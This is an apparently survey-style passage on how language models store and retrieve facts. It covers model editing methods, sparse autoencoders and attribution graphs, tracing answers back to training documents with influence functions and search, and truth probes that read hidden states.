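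Questions asked in reverse are harder still. Guo, Mao and Guo found that editing methods designed for left-to-right models raised accuracy on them by less than three points. In LLaDA, they found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the question into the position of whichever name is visible, so the lookup key depends on the name, the wording and the direction of the question. When they fitted each edit to several partly hidden versions of a sentence, including reversed ones, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent. They had to install a separate association for the reverse direction, which suggests that the network stores the two directions separately. Separate storage is also consistent with GPT-4.1 usually failing to name the other spouse in a marriage it had listed.

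#### Facts that follow from the edited one

If an edit changes which city a model says a building is in, the country it gives should match the new city. Edits mostly fail to produce this kind of consistency. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests of three editing methods on 100 facts about well-known subjects. The methods got between 19 and 26 percent of the logical consequences right. All three scored zero on one test of combining facts, and a result that uniform may partly reflect a flaw in the test.

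A likely cause is that the edited fact sits at the wrong depth. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives the example of a model edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. When asked where the world's tallest building is, the model must first identify the building as the Burj Khalifa, and by then the computation may have passed the layer that holds the edit. The paper proposes inserting copies of the fact at many layers, from the 5th to the 20th. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) supports this explanation. On 100 two-step questions, GPT-2 Large relied on feed-forward blocks in layers 0–10, where simple recall takes place, and also on a second group around layers 17–22. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single layer that stores a fact, because different questions can require the same fact at different depths.

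#### Damage to other facts

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, is meant to keep edits from disturbing other facts. It restricts each change to directions that a sample of existing keys does not use, so the outputs for those keys stay the same. Three keys spread around a plane leave no unused direction, because any two of them already span it, but the keys in a real network leave some of its many dimensions almost unused.

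Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that this protection held for 3,000 successive edits but broke down after about 5,000. Heavily edited models also did worse on ordinary language tasks and on a test of when to refuse a request. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, saw both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail sooner, after 2,000 edits to a version of Llama 3. The same model still worked after 10,000 edits when they computed all of them together. In their analysis, the total change in the weights keeps growing when edits are made one after another, steadily with MEMIT and more slowly with AlphaEdit, but stays bounded when the edits are computed jointly. The model therefore had room for 10,000 new facts, and sequential editing failed because the accumulated changes disturbed everything else the model stored.

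The damage an edit does to a model is not always evidence of where knowledge is stored. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happened because the denominator in ROME's formula can be tiny when the subject is a single token at the start of a prompt, which makes the change to the weights enormous.

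### Sparse autoencoders

Tracing and editing can show that a hidden state matters, but not what it contains. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to break a hidden state into recognisable features. Its encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

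ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h, to leave room for features in superposition. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, collect its hidden states, and train the autoencoder on them to lower

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

with the columns of W_d held at a fixed length. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with few of them. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and bigger errors. Some newer versions drop the second term and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

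The earlier example of three features in a plane shows both a strength and a weakness of the autoencoder. Suppose it has learned the right directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has zero biases. For a text only about football, ReLU sets the negative values of the other two features to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state perfectly from the football feature. For a text about both semiconductors and football, the autoencoder activates the right two features, but at half their correct values, so the rebuilt hidden state is half as long as the original.

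The autoencoder learns its features without labels. Researchers, or a language model they use, look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a label, which may be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Training an autoencoder accomplishes only the first step, and may not be the best way to do it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the values already present in the feed-forward blocks are almost as easy to interpret as an autoencoder's features, and using them doesn't require training a second network.

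### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how they influence one another, so researchers use transcoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder also uses a few features from a large dictionary, but it learns to predict what a feed-forward block will add to the hidden state instead of rebuilding its input. Researchers replace the blocks with transcoders and hold the attention weights and the network's rescaling of its hidden states fixed at their values on the prompt being studied. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, where each contribution is the earlier feature's strength times a fixed number. An attribution graph draws the features as points and the larger contributions as arrows between them.

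The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these two groups of features activate others that favour the word "Austin". A weaker arrow runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two facts and also use a shortcut.

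To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so its answer depends on the intermediate step. The same kind of test could show whether a model computes gallium arsenide's wavelength from the band gap.

Such graphs leave out much of the computation. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report that a model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a single prompt, they add back whatever the transcoders got wrong as "error" points, which influence the answer but have no interpretation. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is a large part of transport. The team found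 the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in a good graph, the arrow from Texas to Austin passes through the weights of the transcoder, which only imitates the original blocks, so it does not identify the weights in Claude that store the name of the state's capital.

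## Tracing knowledge back to training documents

A model's weights contain no record of the documents that shaped them, so researchers have to estimate which training examples are responsible for a given output. This task is called training data attribution. Researchers usually measure a document's influence by how much the output would have changed if the model had been trained without it.

Anyone with the training data could measure one document's effect on a model's answers by deleting the document, retraining the model and comparing the answers. Doing this for every document would take a separate training run for each, which is infeasible for a large model. An influence function estimates the effect of the deletion from the trained model, without retraining. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

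### From deletion to a formula

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by slightly changing how much one document counts in training, instead of deleting it. L(z, θ) is the loss on document z when the network's weights are θ, and θ̂ denotes the weights that training produces.

1. Training on n documents minimises their average loss. Give one document, z, a little extra importance ε, so that training now minimises

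(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's own term, which amounts to deleting it.

2. The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At a minimum the total gradient is zero:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

3. If ε moves away from zero, the weights must move too, or the total would stop being zero. How far they move depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way. The Hessian, H, is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for every pair of weights. Working this out at ε = 0 gives

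dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

4. Let q be the query, for instance the sentence "The band gap of gallium arsenide is 1.42 eV". Its loss changes by its own gradient times the movement of the weights, so deleting z raises it by about

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The factor 1/n is the same for every document and does not affect the ranking. What remains is the influence score:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

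A positive score means that the query would become less probable without z, so z supports the answer.

A network with only two weights shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up the results gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2, so plain similarity ranks A first. Now let the loss curve four times as steeply along the first weight as along the second:

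H = diag(4, 1), so H⁻¹ = diag(¼, 1).

I(A, q) = 2 × ¼ × 2 = 1

I(B, q) = 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

B now ranks first. Steep curvature means that the rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so deleting A moves that weight by only 0.5/n, whereas deleting B moves the second weight by 2/n. Although the query is twice as sensitive to the first weight, the second moves four times as far, so deleting B affects the query more.

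The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. Engineers can modify H so that it has an inverse, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the modified formula no longer estimates the effect of deleting a training document.

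### Approximations for large models

Even a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that avoid computing the Hessian. All three first compress each gradient by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. This produces a much shorter list of numbers, and multiplying two of these lists together gives roughly the same answer as multiplying the full gradients.

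- GradSim ignores curvature and ranks documents by how similar their gradients are to the query's. In the example above it would choose A.
- TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a table of how strongly the entries of the gradients vary together across training documents and queries. Directions that are prominent in nearly all gradients then count for less.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately. The gradient for one table of weights is a product of two lists, the layer's input and the error at its output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently, so it needs only one table for inputs and one for errors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes two million numbers instead of a trillion.

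The product form also explains some of what these methods find. For a single table and a single position in the text, the gradient is δkᵀ, where k is the input and δ the error, and the similarity of two such gradients is

(δ_a · δ_b)(k_a · k_b).

The same overlap k_a · k_b determines how much learning one fact disturbs another. Gradient similarity is therefore high when two texts are about similar subjects and the model makes similar errors on them, even if they state different facts.

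Another group of methods follows the training run, estimating how removing a document from one update would have changed the final weights. These methods do not need the run to have reached a minimum. But most assume plain gradient descent, while developers train nearly all language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for AdamW and checks it by retraining. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, the new formula raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate tested (the learning rate sets the size of each step). For a version of Llama 3 with about a billion weights, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to only 0.28 at the highest learning rate. The remaining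 error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps still to come, so the early part of a long pretraining run is the hardest to trace.

### Searching the text instead

The standard alternative to these methods is BM25, a formula from the 1990s for ranking search results. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. BM25 uses no information about the model, so it would return the same ranking for any model trained on the same documents. It also takes very little computation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BM25 ranked 5,000 documents for 200 queries in a few seconds on an ordinary processor, while a run of EK-FAC (a refined K-FAC) together with two simpler gradient methods took 39 hours on a data-centre GPU.

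To compare the methods, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so that the documents stating each fact were its only possible source. One set of documents taught that certain functions, all made up, always return a particular made-up value. Yu and colleagues tested whether each method ranked the documents about the right function at the top. With one document per function, TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, found about 90 percent of them. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK found less than 10 percent, and EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. BM25 found all of them every time. When Yu and colleagues added lines that copied the wording of the question but described a different function, TRAK fell to almost zero, while BM25 still found at least 89 percent.

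The loss is part of the cause. The gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability p contains the factor 1 − p, so it nearly vanishes once the model has learned the token well. The few words that state a thoroughly learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, and the ranking depends on the other few hundred words. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For the six methods that allow both changes, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. BM25 had an advantage on these facts because each invented function has a name that appears nowhere else. It also did best on a second set of facts, rules for sorting objects by their properties, which had no such names but whose documents and questions shared unusual words.

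Word matching can do well even at predicting influence. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual calculation. They train a finished model briefly towards one of its own outputs, and separately away from it, then rank training passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models. To compare methods, they took one training step on the passages each method had chosen and measured the change in the output's probability. On encyclopedia text, the single passage chosen by BM25, a word-matching method, changed the probability by 159 percent, compared with 134 percent for their own method's choice and 4 percent for TrackStar's. Their method did best with three or more passages. It also did best in a retraining test on literary texts, though that test covered only four outputs.

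Exact text search is stricter than BM25. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, looks up long stretches of a model's output in the training data and returns documents that contain them word for word. A match proves that the text was there to be learned, but not that the model would have answered differently without that document. The search also misses every document that states the same fact in other words. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which finds data that shaped the model's behaviour. Influence functions attempt contributive attribution.

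### Models trained without the evidence

Most earlier evaluations on pretraining data assumed that a document with a high influence score contained something relevant to the output. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences supporting certain facts. One pair was trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The facts came from a benchmark of 7,731 statements, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer above all the alternatives in each of three wordings.

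The team considered only facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the corpus. For each such fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing just one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions. They set this limit because removing all mentions of a name like France would have distorted the whole corpus.

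Filtering reduced accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia and from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on Common Corpus. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the eligible facts right. The filtered model missed 261 of those but still got around 400 right, even though every sentence found to mention both entities in the fact had been removed. It also got some facts right that the full model had missed. For example, Warsaw had been removed from the corpus, so it no longer competed with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

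Sindlinger and colleagues applied the influence functions only to the facts that the filtered models had lost, because the removed sentences had clearly mattered for those facts. Each method ranked the removed sentences together with five million others by how much more they supported the right statement than a wrong one. Precision at 10, here the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that name both parties to the fact, reached at most 35 percent for the Common Corpus model and 26 percent for the Wikipedia model. Such sentences are a tiny fraction of the five million, so the methods do detect a real signal, but most of the sentences they rank highest do not state the fact. The methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten had the same construction.

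For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two parties, and 19 percent named both. Others contained only a phrase like "capital of", or applied it to a different country. About a fifth of the top ten were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues say these fragments rank highly because they scale all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

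Sentences that mention only Paris may still be correct answers, because they are far more common than ones that name both Paris and France and may teach the model which cities are likely answers in general. Some were also among the sentences the team had removed, although they count as misses in the precision figure. The models were small, and the team trained each with only one random seed, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. But the problem also appears in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

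### Deleting documents and retraining

Researchers can also test a tracing method by deleting the documents it ranks highest, retraining the model and counting the answers it no longer gets right. Yu and colleagues did this with mT5-small, a pretrained model with 300 million weights, which they fine-tuned on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples. Annotations record which examples state each fact. The team picked 50 facts that the pretrained model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. These facts had 11,522 supporting examples in total. The team then used each method to select 11,522 examples, deleted them and repeated the fine-tuning from the original pretrained model.

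| Examples deleted | Share of each fact's supporting examples deleted | Accuracy lost on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated supporting examples | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, standard method | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, with both changes to the scoring | 28% | 46 points |

Deleting every example known to state the facts made the model lose four or five of the 50. Models retrained on the complete data with new random seeds lost more, answering only 86 percent of the 50 correctly on average. The losses in the table are measured from that 86 percent. Some of the roughly 14 percent loss from changing seeds was expected, because Yu and colleagues had chosen facts that one particular run got right, and another run will always miss a few of those.

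Deleting the examples EK-FAC chose did much more harm than deleting the annotated examples, few of which EK-FAC had chosen. With the changed scoring, deleting EK-FAC's choices also lowered the score on other facts of the same kinds by about 14 points, compared with one point for the annotated examples. Some of EK-FAC's choices had evidently taught the model how to answer a type of question, so part of the harm went beyond the target facts. The ranking was still fairly specific, because scores on facts of other kinds hardly fell, and scores on the 50 target facts fell about three times as much as scores on other facts of the same kinds.

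mT5 may have partly learned some of these facts in pretraining, since a model can recognise a fact before it can recall it and the experiment counted only recall. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) worked closer to pretraining conditions. They took a model with 572 million weights, trained only on English and code, and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then repeated this with parts of the Persian text removed and tested the models on 500 facts in Persian, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

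| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, all evidence kept | 47.2% |
| None (the English model) | 26.0% |

For the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, the second row means that no Persian sentence contains both names. Removing these joint mentions lowered the model's score by less than half as much as removing every sentence that mentions the subject. Knowledge carried over from English cannot explain the difference, because the English training was the same in both cases. On facts that the model got wrong in English, it scored 30.1 percent in Persian without the joint mentions, close to the 32.1 percent it scored with the complete text. Removing all mentions of the subject lowered the score to 24.4 percent,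 about the level of the English model. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learns the connection across sentences, when one sentence names Einstein and the next says where he died.

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a similar experiment on ordinary pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues altered the text in which the subject and object of a fact occurred together, then reran short stretches of the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They report that the changes suppressed the learning of facts, but that joint mentions did not fully account for which facts the models learned.

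### Why the answer survives

Redundancy is the simplest explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the right answer with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ after training on m documents that state a fact. With ten such documents the probability is 0.9990, and deleting any one of them lowers it to 0.9980. These ten individual effects of about 0.001 add up to about 0.01, but deleting all ten documents lowers the probability by 0.999, about a hundred times as much. Matlin and colleagues also point out that scores for single documents cannot simply be added to give the effect of a group. A method that correctly estimates the effect of single deletions would give a low score to every document that states the band gap of gallium arsenide, even if the model learned the value from them.

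Annotators and search programs also match names, so they can miss evidence that uses a pronoun or an unusual spelling, or a fact spread over two sentences. Filtering by names will therefore leave some evidence behind, and it is hard to measure how much without training another model.

Other facts can also lead a model to the answer. A page that gives the wavelength of gallium arsenide lasers as 870 nanometres implies a band gap of about 1.42 eV without mentioning one. Often the clue is much weaker, such as a Persian name that makes an Iranian birthplace likely, and a model can do well on a multiple-choice test by using such clues. When Oji and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen wrong answers with random ones, the model that had seen no Persian sentence about any of the subjects improved from 32.4 to 42.4 percent. The documents that teach such associations don't state the fact itself,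 so deleting every document that states it leaves the associations in place.

Training noise makes all of these effects harder to see. Two runs on the same data end with different weights, and a fact that one run barely learned may be missing from the other. If a new seed alone changes seven answers out of 50, researchers can't confidently attribute a difference of one or two answers to a deletion without averaging over several runs. Yu and colleagues used eight seeds for the examples each influence method chose, but only three for the annotated examples at the size shown in the table. They estimated the uncertainty on that 9-point loss at about 3 points. Researchers usually can't afford even a second training run for a large language model.

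### Whether a fact has a source

The source of an answer about Yu and colleagues' invented functions is well defined, because the model could have learned it only from the documents they wrote. The same is nearly true of an obscure fact that appears on one web page. The source for the band gap of gallium arsenide can only be a large collection of documents. If a model has inferred something that no document states, the inference has no source in the ordinary sense, though the training data still made it possible.

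Even with complete access to the training data, the answer to "Which document did this come from?" depends on what change to the data one has in mind. Matlin and colleagues distinguish deleting a document, giving it slightly more or less weight, and replacing the whole data mixture. An estimate for one of these changes does not justify a conclusion about another. The answer also depends on whether one deletes a single document or a group, and on whether the result should hold for one training run or for the average of many. Because the question specifies none of this, two careful methods can give different answers without either being wrong.

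The choice of method depends partly on the purpose of the tracing. Suppose a model gives the band gap of gallium arsenide as 0.19 eV. Text search is the right tool for someone checking the figure, because documents that state it may show that it came from a calculation known to be inaccurate. A developer who wants the next model to stop giving that answer needs to know which deletions from the training data would change it, and a list of documents containing "0.19" could be a poor guide. Paying authors for their contribution is harder to justify on present evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken influence scores could lead to unfair payment or undeserved blame. Outsiders cannot do any of this tracing when a developer keeps its training data secret.

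### Tracing a circuit instead of an answer

An influence function does not have to start from an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use one to find the training text that builds a particular part of the network. They replace the query's loss with a measure f of how well that part does its job, and restrict the calculation to the part's own weights, θ_s:

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f, with all gradients and H taken over θ_s.

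The minus sign appears because f measures success and L measures error. A positive score means that giving z more weight would strengthen the part.

Chen and colleagues applied this mainly to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. These heads form fairly suddenly during training. For four small models with 14 to 160 million weights, they ranked all the training text from the period in which the heads appear, then repeated that part of the training with some of the text deleted or duplicated. Deleting the highest-ranked text, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating it made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same amount of random text had little effect.

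The most influential text was highly repetitive. Much of it was LaTeX and XML code, and some consisted of meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This is consistent with a mechanism that copies patterns. A language model wrote programs to generate artificial text with the same structure, and adding that text raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16 percent across the four models. Artificial text derived from the smallest model helped the largest model more than text derived from the largest model itself did.

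However, no small set of documents was indispensable. Induction heads continued to develop when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95 percent of the text in the period they studied, and the models with deleted or duplicated text eventually reached similar scores. Particular documents changed how fast the heads formed, but nearly any sufficiently large sample of the corpus could produce them. Common facts may also have many interchangeable sources, but this experiment tested a general skill, and stored facts may behave differently. The calculation covers only a document's direct effect on the chosen weights. If a document improves an earlier head that supplies input to an induction head, the document's score doesn't include that effect.

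### Using attribution to choose training data

Matlin and colleagues propose judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data. A ranking of documents is mainly useful for the training run that produced it, and the documents that improved a model most in the past may not improve it further. An explanation of the ranking can be reused on other data. For example, if repetitive code speeds up the formation of induction heads, a developer can look for repetitive code in a new corpus without computing influence scores there.

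Their main example is an earlier study of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half of all documents reduced it by 33 percent, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then scored tokens instead of documents and discouraged the model from learning the worst passages, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion weights. As with Yu and colleagues' invented functions, a few words caused most of the effect, and scores for whole documents had hidden this.

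Matlin and colleagues' proposal would fail, by their own condition, if rules derived from attribution did not beat less compute-intensive ways of selecting data on a corpus the rules were not derived from. The comparison must include the compute used to find the rules. Matlin and colleagues report no experiment, and the toxicity study does not meet this standard because it tested its selections on the same corpus and did not count the compute used in the search. Passing the test would show only that a rule works, and, as they acknowledge, the explanation behind it could still be wrong. Users also could not learn from a rule that improves the next model which documents contributed to an answer from the present one.

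## Reading knowledge from hidden states with probes

A complete list of the documents behind an answer would not show what the network computes when it gives that answer. Researchers use probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states, to study some of this computation in language models and in models of proteins and cells. Several studies have used probes to argue that language models encode correct answers they do not give.

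### Training and testing a probe

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, run the model on each, and record the hidden state h at one layer, usually at the last token. A linear probe turns h into a score,

s = w · h + b,

where w has one number for each entry of h, and b is a single number. A positive score means "true". With labels y of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, training chooses w and b to lower

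Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + λ‖w‖².

A true statement with a score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, while a false one with the same score adds about 3.05. The second term keeps the numbers in w small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used this formula to train probes to detect what a user's request requires, such as outside information or an action like booking a flight. They trained a probe for each layer, then used one set of requests to pick the best layer and another to measure accuracy.

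Linear probes are deliberately simple, because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself. A linear probe does much the same calculation as a single neuron in the next feed-forward block, so any information it can extract is in a form the network could easily use.

Researchers often report a probe's AUC (area under the curve) instead of its accuracy. The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true statement has the higher score, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the order is right in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC measures how well the scores rank the statements, regardless of the cutoff between "true" and "false". Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the AUC at 0.75, but with the same cutoff the probe would call every statement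 true and its accuracy would be 50 percent.

### What else could explain a high score

A probe might do well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity. The network's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

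The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) slightly overstates what high selectivity shows when it treats it as a sign that the hidden state encodes the property itself. High selectivity makes memorisation unlikely, but the probe may still be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, such as the topic or the phrasing. Researchers therefore also test probes on material that differs systematically from the training examples. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used logic problems built on 30 argument patterns, each filled in with 20 topics. They trained each probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the one left out, so it could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

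Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. Most of the failures were fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text. Choo and colleagues, by contrast, found that probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points on requests with misleading wording. In one such request, the user states how many cables a report called "Current Stock" lists, then asks for that number. The title makes it seem as if answering requires checking live inventory, although the number is already in the request.

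The hardest baseline to beat is a probe on another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Overall, probes on that model's own hidden states did no better than probes on a different model's. The models succeeded and failed on mostly the same questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions were hard. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own knowledge is therefore information about the question.

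### Probing without labels

People cannot label statements whose truth they do not know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
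2. Record the hidden state for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from the "Yes" states, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply read the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by lowering

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises that. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

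Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered questions to mislead the model, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82 percent. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two sides means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

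In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimise this loss without detecting truth. For any property g of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions a bird, a probe with p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g has probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them is always 0. Both terms of the loss are then 0, so a probe that detects mentions of birds is a perfect solution. The solution that training finds depends on which property is most prominent in the hidden states.

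They confirmed this with film reviews, which the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, also chosen at random. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. Using the main direction in which the paired hidden states differ gave much the same results as CCS, so the consistency requirement contributed little to the results.

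*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by changing how it normalises the hidden states. But once this removes one distracting property, the method picks out the next most prominent one, which need not be knowledge either. The Alice result also resembles a problem that worried Christiano and colleagues, that a reporter might learn what a person would conclude rather than what is true.

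### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

With labels, probes have produced some of the best evidence that models hold more facts than their answers show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method separates right answers from plausible wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

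This is close to an AUC computed within a single question. An external score can use only the model's token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for answer length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and answer. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

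They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on marriages, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. On average, K was 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 and 14 percent for Llama 3.

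One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, its probability of replying "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses". For 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it.

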